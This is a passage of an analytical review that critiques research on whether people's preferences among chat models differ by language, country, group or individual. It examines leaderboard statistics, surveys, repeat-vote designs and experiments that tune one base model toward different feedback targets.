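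The gap between the highest and lowest score was far wider within a single language than in the pooled ranking, by two orders of magnitude according to the abstract. Moondra and colleagues conclude that speakers of one language largely agree with each other but disagree with speakers of other languages, so pooling their votes makes opposed preferences look like noise. They therefore propose replacing the single ranking with a small portfolio of models.

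Having very few votes can also produce a wide gap. Each vote compares two models, so in 50 votes each of the 52 models appears fewer than twice on average. If a model appears once and wins, the Bradley-Terry formula has no finite best score for it, because raising its score always makes that win more likely. The size of the gap then depends on when the program stops searching, or on any limit it places on the scores. In the pooled ranking, 277 points separate first from last. A gap of even 2,000 points would mean odds of 100,000 to 1, which 50 votes could not establish.

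The paper also scores each ranking on the same votes used to fit it. If 50 voters chose by flipping coins, a ranking with 52 adjustable scores would "predict" most of their votes with near certainty but do no better than chance on the next 50. The usual safeguard is to fit the ranking to some of the votes and test it on the rest, but Moondra and colleagues report no such test. Their language rankings predict winners more confidently than the pooled ranking, but this is to be expected from small groups, whether or not languages differ.

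The paper includes a control that fits rankings to groups of votes drawn at random. These groups showed much narrower gaps than the language groups. If the random groups were as small as the language groups, this is good evidence that small numbers of votes are not the whole explanation, since they would have widened the gaps in both. But the paper does not state how many votes the random groups contained. If they were much larger, we would expect narrower gaps anyway, and the control rules out very little.

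Even a control of the right size would not rule out other explanations, such as repeat voting. Grouping by language keeps one person's votes together, while random drawing spreads them over many groups. Latin, for example, has its own ranking, and if one person cast most of the Latin votes, the ranking would look consistent because it reflects that person's taste.

A more serious problem is that a model's skill can vary by language. A model that writes clumsy Hungarian will lose among Hungarian speakers even if they want the same behaviour as everyone else, which gives Hungarian a distinctive and consistent ranking. The paper's conclusion calls language the driving factor in how well models perform, which fits a difference in skill at least as well as a difference in opinion.

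Rankings from larger groups, such as speakers of one language family, are less affected by chance, and they still seem to differ. The five models at the top of the pooled ranking each move an average of 5 to 14 places in the rankings for language families. Grok-4, third in the pooled ranking, comes last in the family that includes Arabic, Hausa and Maltese. But it was one of the newest models in the data, so few Arabic speakers may have rated it.

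Among languages with at least 100 votes, Moondra and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of votes in a language and how well the pooled ranking predicted them. This counts against the idea that speakers of different languages have opposite preferences. If they did, the pooled ranking should predict votes well in the languages with the most votes and poorly in those with few.

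The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of decisive votes that cancel out because a vote for $A$ over $B$ offsets a vote for $B$ over $A$. The share is nearly two-thirds in the abstract and 72.28 per cent in the introduction. Neither figure shows that groups disagree. If 100 votes on a pair split 64 to 36, 36 votes on each side cancel, or 72 per cent of the total. This would happen if everyone had the same mild preference for $A$ and voted a little erratically. Arena also pairs closely matched models more often than others, which increases the cancelling.

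The pooled ranking clearly separates strong models from weak ones, although the abstract also claims that the top 50 are statistically indistinguishable because the best would beat the 50th in only 53 per cent of votes (57 by the paper's own base-10 formula). That claim uses a 50-point gap taken from Arena's website. In the votes the paper analyses, the first and 50th models are 268 points apart, so the best would win 82 per cent of votes by the base-10 formula and 66 per cent by the conversion in the paper's appendix, which gives lower figures.

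Arena and HUMAINE tested some of the same models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both. The June 2025 version of Magistral Medium, which young Americans ranked first, came last of 52 in the pooled Arena ranking. This gap is far larger than any difference between age groups in HUMAINE.

This difference could have many causes. Arena's voters come from all over the world and often ask about code or mathematics. HUMAINE's participants had to talk for at least three turns, which may favour models that are good at sustaining a conversation. The two platforms may also have run Magistral with different settings. The choice of voters and procedure can change a model's ranking much more than the voters' age does.

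### The same answers in five countries

A study must show people in different places the same answers if it is to separate what they want from what they ask and from how well a model writes their language. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing this. The team, mostly from Meta, surveyed 3,000 adults in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples chosen to represent each country's population. Each participant saw 20 of 60 prompts, on everyday matters such as travel, public speaking and difficult conversations with a parent, and picked the best of four short answers to each.

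Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four answers. One was its default, and the other three came from prompts asking for contrasting values. The researchers chose these three to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale. Professional translators then put the answers into the other languages. Half of the Indian participants read them in Hindi and half in English.

Most of the prompts used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. For example, someone struggling with a loss might get an answer about the strength faith can bring, or one saying only that healing takes time.

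The five countries hardly differed on either scale. Within each country, people's scores spread widely around the middle. This is surprising, because the same scales separate countries clearly when people answer survey questions about God, abortion or national pride. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday requests don't bring out those differences. In PRISM, by contrast, the ranking of models shifted between regions, but participants wrote their own prompts, and many wrote about controversial subjects.

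National surveys may be a poor guide to which model people would choose. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models' opinions are consistently far from those of people in some countries, including Bangladesh, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Myanmar. But an Egyptian who disagrees with a model about religion may still be happy with its help on a wedding speech.

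The spread of scores within countries is less certain than a sample of 15,000 suggests, because each participant's score rests on few choices. About 70 per cent of the prompts used one of the two scales, so a participant saw roughly seven for each scale if the split was even. The main analysis excludes prompts where the participant picked the default answer, which Americans did 61 per cent of the time. That leaves about three choices per scale for a typical American. Someone choosing at random among the remaining answers would often get a clearly traditional or clearly secular score from three choices, and a population of such people would centre on the middle and spread out in every direction, much as the real participants did. Some of the spread is surely genuine, but the distribution alone can't show how much. The similarity between countries is better established, because averaging over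 3,000 people in each country nearly removes this noise.

Choices of the default answer varied more from country to country.

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default answer |
|---|---|
| US | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

The default was popular everywhere, since random choice would have given it a share of only 25 per cent, and it was much more popular in the US than in India. That gap could reflect a real difference in taste. It could also reflect language, since the US was the only country where everyone read the answers in the original English, or more careless clicking in India, which would pull the Indian figure towards 25 per cent.

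Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge which values their answers expressed. In English, nearly all the models expressed secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41 per cent of the participants' scores fell within the range that the models covered. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

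The 41 per cent figure probably overstates the mismatch. Each model's score averages many more prompts than each person's, so people would look more varied than models even if they weren't. Leaving out the default answer also removes many cases where people chose what the models usually offer. When Zhang and colleagues put those choices back, people's scores moved towards self-expression. In every country, though, a substantial minority stayed on the survival side, and opinion on the traditional scale remained balanced. The available models, at least in English, did not cover the range of answers that people chose.

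Any ranking of existing models can hide disagreement between groups, because voters can only compare the answers they are shown, and those answers cover a narrow range. Suppose half of a country wants religious comfort from a chatbot and the other half doesn't. If all 28 models on a leaderboard give secular comfort, both halves may judge them on length or clarity and rank them identically. The small shifts by politics and ethnicity in HUMAINE are equally consistent with groups wanting the same things and with groups never seeing an answer they would have disagreed about.

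Sampling the same models repeatedly does little to help. When a model answered a prompt four times, at least one answer was traditional in only 15 per cent of cases on average, and at least one expressed survival values in 30 per cent. The models could give more varied answers when asked to. The figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent when the researchers requested four answers at once that represented diverse values.

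They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts. This overlap lets researchers check whether a person who prefers the traditional answer to one prompt also prefers it on the next. The survey's three or so choices per scale were too few to establish this.

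## Telling real disagreement from noise, topic and skill

Suppose half of all users prefer model $A$ to model $B$ 90 per cent of the time, and the other half prefer $B$ 90 per cent of the time. Their pooled votes split evenly, as they would if everyone tossed a coin. If each person votes only once, recruiting more voters does not help distinguish the two cases, because both still produce an even split.

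A second vote from each person does help. In the divided population, someone who leans towards $A$ votes for it twice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and votes for $B$ twice with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so her two votes agree 82 per cent of the time. Two coin tosses agree 50 per cent of the time. More generally, let $p$ be the probability that a particular person picks $A$, and let $m$ and $V$ be the mean and variance of $p$ across the population. Then

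$$P(\text{two votes from one person agree}) = m^2 + (1-m)^2 + 2V$$

The part without $V$ is the chance that votes from two different people agree. So $V$, the variance in people's preferences, is half the difference between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. In the divided population, these rates are 82 and 50 per cent, so $V$ is 0.16.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who cast each vote, no standard estimator that picks the values that best fit the data can reliably recover how much people's preferences vary. So votes from anonymous visitors, however many, can't show how divided those visitors are.

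Learning whether people differ takes far fewer votes per person than learning what any one of them wants. If 1,000 people each compare the same two models, $A$ and $B$, twice, the share who pick the same model both times is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. That is enough to detect a population in which people's probabilities of picking $A$ typically differ from the average by 20 points, since this share is then 8 points higher than if everyone had the average probability. Showing that one particular person picks $A$ 60 per cent of the time rather than 50 takes about 100 votes from her on that pair.

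Repeated votes also help measure how strongly people feel. Suppose 70 of 100 users mildly prefer $A$ and pick it 73 per cent of the time, while the other 30 strongly prefer $B$ and pick it 98 per cent of the time. If each user votes once, $A$ wins with about 52 per cent of the vote. But the average preference on the Bradley-Terry scale favours $B$, because the minority's preference is about four times as strong. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeats per user and task are needed to recover that average. The approach assumes that people who choose more consistently also care more, which is plausible but hard to check.

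### How consistent one person is

Few studies of chat models ask people to repeat a judgement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how assistants should use stored information about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. Leaving ties aside, someone who picks her favourite 80 per cent of the time would choose the same answer twice about 68 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

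Two people with the same tastes would then also agree on only 68 per cent of those pairs. If a study finds that raters disagree with each other about a third of the time, their own inconsistency may explain all of it. The 68 per cent figure is rough because it comes from only 75 comparisons. Its margin of error is about 11 points, and more if some of the ten people were much more erratic than others. The scale also included "about the same", so some participants may have become indifferent without switching sides.

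Participants who had called an answer only slightly better were less consistent than those who had called it much better. The researchers kept only the stronger judgements for their later tests, which makes sense for testing a model against clear preferences but would make users seem more decided than they are.

People seem to be more consistent on some other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, then rated the same pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed, and their ratings were highly consistent. But judging similarity is probably easier than deciding which answer is better.

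Reversing the order matters because some people favour one side of the screen. Someone who always clicks on the left agrees with herself every time if the order stays the same, and never if it is reversed. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) deals with this in the analysis by estimating a common ranking, along with each person's departures from it and bias towards one position.

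Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had several models judge the same items three times. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, even the most reliable model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 per cent of cases.

### Rankings for 115 single users

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used an early public set of Chatbot Arena votes that, unlike the votes Moondra and colleagues analysed, labels each voter with a number. Of 13,383 users, 115 had voted at least 25 times. These users had sent an average of 59 prompts, and the most active had sent 380. For each of them, the researchers computed a personal ranking of up to 20 models and measured its rank correlation with the ranking from everyone's votes. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the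 reverse order.

The average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, and 57 per cent of users had a correlation below 0.1. The average was 0.43 with Elo ratings computed from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that many users' preferences differ fundamentally from the consensus, and that a global leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

Their significance tests compare these averages with zero, but zero is the wrong baseline. Users with identical tastes would not produce identical rankings from so few votes. Each vote involves two models, so 59 votes over 20 models give each model about six appearances, and the standard error of a win rate after six contests is about 0.2. Suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.12, which is an assumption, though a reasonable one for a mix of strong and weak models. The expected correlation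 between a user's observed win rates and the true ones is then

$$\frac{0.12}{\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.206^2}} \approx 0.50$$

Even if all 115 users had the same preferences, their personal rankings would correlate only about 0.5 with the true order. The correlation would be 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and 0.61 with one of 0.16. The reported Elo average of 0.43 is well within that range. The true baseline is probably a little under 0.5, because a few very active users raise the average number of votes and most of the others have fewer than 59.

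The same formula shows that this sample could reveal little about users' personal tastes. The table compares users with identical preferences to users whose personal tastes affect win rates as much as the shared differences between models do.

| Votes per user | Expected correlation, identical tastes | Expected correlation, strong personal tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 59 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
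| 100 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 380 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

At 59 votes per person, a population with strong personal tastes looks almost the same as one with none. Telling them apart takes hundreds of votes per person, and few of the 115 people had voted that often. The data allow a partial check, because the correlation should keep rising with the number of votes if noise is the main cause and level off if taste is.

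The Bradley-Terry figure of 0.04 is far below what noise in the win rates would produce, so it needs a different explanation. Part of the reason must be that a model which wins or loses every contest has no finite score, as in the Arena's small language groups. At the minimum of 25 votes, a typical model appears two or three times. In even contests without ties, a model wins or loses all of them half the time if it appears twice, and a quarter of the time if it appears three times. A mediocre model that won both its contests can then rank above a strong one that won five out of six. The formula also adjusts for the strength of opponents, whose scores are just as uncertain, so an error in one score spreads to others.

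Elo ratings can't become extreme after a few contests because each result changes them only slightly. Every model starts at 1,000, and with the settings that Gârbacea and colleagues used, a win or loss against an equal opponent shifts its rating by 16 points. After half a dozen contests, a model's rating roughly reflects its wins minus its losses.

Gârbacea and colleagues instead suggest that the two methods differ because Bradley-Terry scores are more sensitive to individual taste, while Elo smooths each user's ranking towards the aggregate. But a user's Elo ratings depend only on her own votes and a starting value that is the same for every model, so there is no aggregate for them to move towards. If her votes did not reflect the common order at all, her ratings would not either, on average. Elo's 0.43 therefore shows that the votes do reflect it, and the Bradley-Terry figure of 0.04 must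 come mostly from the calculation. That figure is so low that something besides instability may be involved, such as how the program treated pairs of models that a user never compared.

A simulation could show whether the published correlations reflect real disagreement between users. It would keep each user's actual list of model pairs but replace the votes with random ones drawn from the pooled win rates, so that all the simulated users had the same tastes. It would then rank the models with the same two programs. If the simulated users' Bradley-Terry rankings also had an average correlation near 0.04, the published figure would be no evidence of disagreement. If their Elo rankings had an average correlation of 0.6, the real users' 0.43 would be good evidence of it. Another test would be to split each real user's votes in half and check whether adding one half to everyone else's votes improves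 predictions of the other half.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Noise also affects pooled rankings, particularly at the top. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first on a leaderboard. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recomputed the ranking to confirm the change.

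When two votes were removed from a set of 57,477 Arena votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost first place to GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version of the same model. In the deleted votes, the earlier version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such votes have unusual influence because unexpected results change Bradley-Terry scores more. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of winning and lost, its score falls nearly twice as much as it would after losing to an equal.

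| Data | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

This is less damning than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues chose the votes whose deletion would most affect the ranking. Deleting two votes at random would almost certainly change nothing. The result shows that the top two models were practically tied, as one might expect of two versions of GPT-4. Basketball rankings are nearly as fragile, and people don't conclude from this that the games are meaningless. Changing the top-ranked model on MT-Bench took many more deletions, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench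 also compares only six models, so the gap between first and second may have been larger.

The remedies are more of a concern for anyone studying disagreement, because they could remove real differences in taste along with the noise. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as a judge, and it rated both deleted votes as atypical. The two voters may have clicked carelessly, or they may have preferred the weaker model's answer for reasons that most people don't share, and we can't tell which from a single vote. Huang and colleagues also suggest filtering out uninformative prompts, and note that subjective topics such as poetry and film recommendations may not meaningfully separate the top models. Filtering out those topics would make the ranking more stable, but they are probably where tastes differ most.

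### When topic or skill looks like taste

Two votes from one person can distinguish lasting differences from random variation, but those differences may be in what people ask rather than what they prefer. Suppose everyone prefers $A$ for programming 80 per cent of the time and $B$ for personal advice 80 per cent of the time. A user who asks about programming in nine prompts out of ten will pick $A$ in 74 per cent of her votes, and one who asks for advice in nine out of ten will pick it in 26 per cent. For each user, two votes will match 62 per cent of the time. The two users seem to have opposite tastes, even though they have the same preferences on any given prompt.

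The Arena's most active users ask about very different things. Gârbacea and colleagues found that one user's prompts fell into four topics, mainly history and government, while another's covered more than 20. Users' writing also ranged from full, formal sentences to unpunctuated fragments, and a model that handles fragments poorly will lose votes from people who write them.

Gârbacea and colleagues then tried to predict each user's model ratings from their topics and writing style. Their predictions had 35 per cent less error than guessing the average ratings for Elo, and 12 per cent less for Bradley-Terry. The test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose their prediction program's design by its error on the same 18, so it would probably do worse on new people. Even if the result held up, it might only mean that some models are better at history and others at code.

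The most direct way to remove differences in topic is to show many people the same prompt and the same answers, as Zhang and colleagues did for part of Community Alignment. But people are then judging answers to questions they didn't ask. Someone who isn't thinking of leaving her job may well like a blunt answer about quitting more than she might if she were facing the decision herself.

To match by topic, a researcher sorts the prompts into subjects and compares users only within a subject. This lets people ask their own questions and works on votes that already exist. But the subjects are broad. "Health" includes both a sore knee and a cancer diagnosis, so two users in that group may want very different things from a model only because they asked different questions.

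Neither remedy rules out differences in skill. Raters may disagree because they use different languages, as in the Arena's rankings by language, or because they know different things. Suppose a nurse and an accountant compare the same two answers to a question about a painkiller, and one is well laid out but gives the wrong dose. The nurse spots the error and votes against that answer, while the accountant votes for it, and both would vote the same way a week later. They disagree consistently on the same prompt, even though both want a correct answer. To exclude such cases, researchers have to check the answers for errors, or compare versions of one base model and test whether the tuning changed its accuracy.

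Consistently preferring a model's answer to a single prompt also doesn't mean preferring that model. A person may reliably prefer $A$'s answer about grief and $B$'s answer about tax. Preference heterogeneity matters to a developer only when people differ in which model, or which kind of behaviour, they favour across many prompts.

A single experiment could separate most of these effects. For example, 500 people might each judge answers to the same 50 prompts, with the models' names hidden and the order random, then repeat ten of those judgements a week later. The repeats would measure noise, differences between people on the same prompt would measure disagreement about answers, and each person's consistency across prompts would show whether they have lasting favourites. This would take 30,000 votes, about a third as many as the decisive votes Moondra and colleagues analysed.

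### People who rate the model they chose

In the Arena, HUMAINE and PRISM, the researchers or their software decide which models a person sees, whereas people in satisfaction surveys rate products they picked themselves. In August 2026 the polling company YouGov published British satisfaction scores for AI tools (Sellers, 2026, *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?*). YouGov asked only current and former users of each product, and subtracted the share who were dissatisfied from the share who were satisfied. Claude scored 56.2, Gemini 46.5 and ChatGPT 46.0.

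Far fewer people have tried Claude than ChatGPT, and those who have are not a random sample, so we can't conclude that people like Claude's behaviour best. YouGov's *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) found that 92.7 per cent of British AI users had heard of ChatGPT and 36.6 per cent had heard of Claude. When asked which tool they most liked using, 30.0 per cent chose ChatGPT and 4.3 per cent chose Claude. Knowledge workers chose Claude more often (7.5 per cent) than frontline workers did (2.1 per cent). In the US, Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 10 per cent of adults under 30 ever use Claude, compared with 1 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

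A product that only enthusiasts try can score higher than one that most people would prefer. Suppose $B$ would satisfy 30 people in 100 and disappoint the other 70. If only the 30 who would like it try it, $B$ scores 100. All 100 try the better-known $A$, which satisfies 75 and disappoints 25, so it scores 75 − 25 = 50. If all 100 had tried $B$ as well, it would have scored 30 − 70 = −40. Nothing suggests that Claude's position is this extreme, but we can't tell from the survey how large the effect is. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* raises a similar doubt, noting that people come across some assistants on their devices but have to seek out others.

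The mix of current and former users also affects the scores. Among current users, DeepSeek came first with 77.2 and Claude second with 74.5, but DeepSeek was seventh in the combined list, with 35.1. If the combined score is an average of the two groups weighted by size, only about a third of DeepSeek's raters still used it, compared with about two-thirds of Claude's. With Claude's mix, DeepSeek would have scored about 55, almost the same as Claude. People may have stopped using DeepSeek because they disliked its answers, but they may also have only been trying it out of curiosity, or have worried about their data.

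Claude again came first in the American edition of the survey, with a score of 59.3 (Sellers, *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with*). ChatGPT scored 72.5 among current users and −2.8 among former ones. Some of that gap is to be expected, since people who are unhappy with a product tend to stop using it.

Another American survey produced a different ranking. *Gemini Tops Co-Pilot and ChatGPT In Large Survey* (McIntyre, 2026) reports results from the American Customer Satisfaction Index, which surveyed 2,711 people in March 2026. Gemini scored 76 out of 100, while Claude and ChatGPT tied on 73. Paying users were happier, giving Gemini 82 and ChatGPT 80. They may get a better model, but they also liked the product enough to pay for it.

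In YouGov's data, current users of every leading assistant were fairly content with it, with scores of 66.6 for ChatGPT and 64.2 for Gemini. People may have different tastes and have each found a model that suits them, or the assistants may be about equally good and people may not much mind which one they use. A trial that randomly switched people from their usual assistant to another could distinguish these explanations. If people had sorted themselves by taste, satisfaction would fall whichever way they switched, and it would stay lower after they got used to the new product.

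## Training the same base model toward different targets

Few studies have trained one base model toward several targets and had the same people judge each version. This design avoids a problem with satisfaction surveys, whose respondents have chosen the product they rate. In the fullest attempt, PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that people preferred versions tuned on human ratings to the standard version, but that tuning a model to each individual added little beyond tuning it on everyone's ratings together. Earlier experiments varied the written principles a model was trained to follow, or the group of people whose ratings it was trained on.

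### Principles written by the public

Anthropic trains its models partly on written principles, and in 2023 it tested what happens when members of the public supply those principles. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, it recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that this kind of training can't enforce, such as keeping up with current events, which left 275 rules.

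They chose statements with support across groups, not simply the most popular ones. A program sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and each statement's score was the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other. A statement that 87 per cent of each group supports scores 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.76. One that 98 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller group support scores 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69, although slightly more people agree with it overall. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the first statement would be included.

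This protects the smaller of the two groups, but a minority spread across both has little influence. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Most statements were not very divisive. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points, and Huang and colleagues conclude that people tended to agree on how chatbots should behave. But these were stated preferences about general rules, and two people who both vote for honesty may still want different answers when they ask whether to quit their jobs.

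The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping the training text, human feedback, settings and random seed the same. About half of the ideas appeared in both sets. The public's principles put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. These differences affected some answers. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's principles explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a difference in skill is unlikely to have affected the votes.

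Paid American raters talked to two models at a time and voted for the better response, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. On helpfulness, the public's model scored 6 and Anthropic's scored 8 on the Elo scale, a difference well within the margin of error. On harm, they scored 0 and 22. With a 22-point gap, the higher-scoring model would win 53 per cent of votes, and Huang and colleagues call the gap only just statistically significant. It is unclear which model did better on harm, because the paper labels the same scores "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another.

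This even result has several possible explanations. The models may have given nearly the same answers to most prompts, especially since both were trained on the same set of harmful requests, which was not chosen to bring out differences between the two sets of principles. It was also unclear how closely either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how well models trained this way follow specific principles. Or the raters may have disagreed about which model was better, and their votes cancelled out. The raters also hadn't written the principles, and they judged helpfulness and harm rather than which model they would want to use. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the public prefers a model trained on its own rules.

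### Feedback from different groups

A target can also differ because different people supplied the ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. A model without safety training had written the answers, so some were offensive. All participants rated answers from the same set of 1,761, so differences between groups are unlikely to come from differences in topic.

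Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating rather than a difference in points on the five-point scale. People in the same group also disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity within each group.

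The researchers used DPO to fine-tune copies of seven models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups being compared. GPT-4o-mini then scored the results. Models tuned on women's feedback were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those tuned on men's. Emotional awareness was 4.9 points higher with liberals' feedback than with conservatives', and 4.6 points higher with White participants' feedback than with Black participants'.

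Fine-tuning reduced toxicity much more than the choice of whose ratings to use did. Training on everyone's ratings reduced it by 24 points, about seven times the difference between training on women's feedback and training on men's. The choice of group mattered more for emotional awareness. Fine-tuning raised it by 8.3 points in total, and the differences between groups were more than half that size.

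Models trained on feedback from the groups that saw more emotional awareness in the original answers scored lower on it. Perhaps generous raters mark fewer answers as poor, which gives the training fewer examples of what to avoid. But GPT-4o-mini's scores may also match liberal and White raters' views of emotional awareness more closely. In that case, a model tuned on Black participants' feedback could get a lower score and still suit Black users better. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but Ali and colleagues report no ratings of the finished models by users from any group. Their experiment shows that a group's feedback changes a model's behaviour, but not whether the group likes the change.

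They also varied how they recorded and combined the toxicity ratings.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | 24.2 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | 22.5 |
| All ratings except neutral ones, two-point scale | 19.8 |
| Average rating for each answer | 22.9 |
| Majority rating for each answer | 15.8 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | 14.6 |
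| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information that majority voting discards. The table is also consistent with a simpler explanation, which is that averaging about three noisy ratings per answer estimates a shared opinion better than one rating does. That would explain why averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, while using a single rater did much worse. The amount of data may matter too. Raters agreed completely on only about 15 per cent of answers, or roughly 260, so unless the researchers made the training sets equal in size, the last row mostly shows the effect of having very little data.

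Whichever explanation is right, keeping all the ratings still produces one model with one target. That target may be better for everyone, but people with minority views don't get a model of their own.

### Four versions for 530 people

In PRISM-X, 530 returning participants compared four versions of Llama, including models trained on their own ratings. The participants came from 52 countries, though nearly half lived in the UK or the US. The generic model was the untouched Llama, the pooled model was tuned on everyone's ratings, and the individual model was trained on the same ratings but also learned a separate code for each person. The prompted model had a description of the user in its system prompt. For half of the participants this description was purely demographic, and for the other half it included a summary that GPT-4o had written from their past conversations and ratings.

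The pooled model minimises the average DPO loss, $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where the margin $\Delta$ measures how far training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one. If one person prefers the blunt answer about quitting a job and another prefers the warm one, their ratings cancel out and the model learns nothing from that pair of answers.

The individual model avoids this deadlock by calculating the margin separately for each person. Its loss is

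$$-\alpha \log \sigma(\Delta_u) - (1-\alpha) \log \sigma(\Delta_0)$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the margin when the model receives person $u$'s code along with the prompt, $\Delta_0$ is the margin with a generic code meant for strangers, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The model can now favour the blunt answer by a margin of 1 for one person and the warm answer by the same margin for the other. The personal part of the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 for both of them, while the generic part stays at 0.69.

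Each code takes up the space of ten tokens, the units in which a model reads text, but it consists of learned numbers that don't correspond to actual words. The training program builds each code by learning a set of components that everyone shares and a personal set of weights for mixing them. If one component made answers blunter, someone who kept choosing blunt answers would get a large weight on it. Because everyone shares the components, a person with few ratings can benefit from what the program learned from people with similar tastes.

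Each participant completed four conversation trials, one each about anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject, and their emotional wellbeing, which had not been a topic in PRISM. In each trial they wrote an opening prompt, saw one answer from every model, and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100, and bidding for a weekly subscription to each. The models' positions on the screen were random.

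### Which version people preferred

| Model | Favourite first answer | Rating compared with generic | Weekly bid compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 points | +43 cents |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 points | +33 cents |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 points | −22 cents |

All three measures put the models in the same order, and both tuned models clearly beat the generic one. The individual model's lead over the pooled one was much smaller. Kirk and colleagues estimate that in the final rankings the individual model placed above the generic model 59 per cent of the time and above the pooled model 51 per cent of the time, leads of about 63 and 7 Elo points. The 51 per cent has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way, so the rankings don't establish that the individual model was better than the pooled one.

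The individual model's ratings were higher than the pooled model's by a statistically significant 1.46 points, but the size of this lead depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. In 6.7 per cent of conversations, participants saw an error message instead of an answer. A failure on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points, and the pooled model failed most often. The main analysis adjusts for these errors. Without the adjustment, the individual model leads by 4.0 points. When Kirk and colleagues excluded everyone who had seen an error, leaving 399 people, this lead shrank to 0.4 points, while the pooled model's lead over the generic one grew from 4.33 to 5.79 points. The evidence for pooled tuning is therefore much stronger than the evidence for individual tuning.

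The bids followed a similar pattern. The average bid was $2.96 a week, and participants bid about 15 per cent more for the individual model than for the generic one. The 10-cent gap between the two tuned models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Under the rules, the best strategy was to bid honestly, because anyone who bid more than a hidden price would pay only that price. But nobody paid, and participants learned afterwards that no subscriptions were available.

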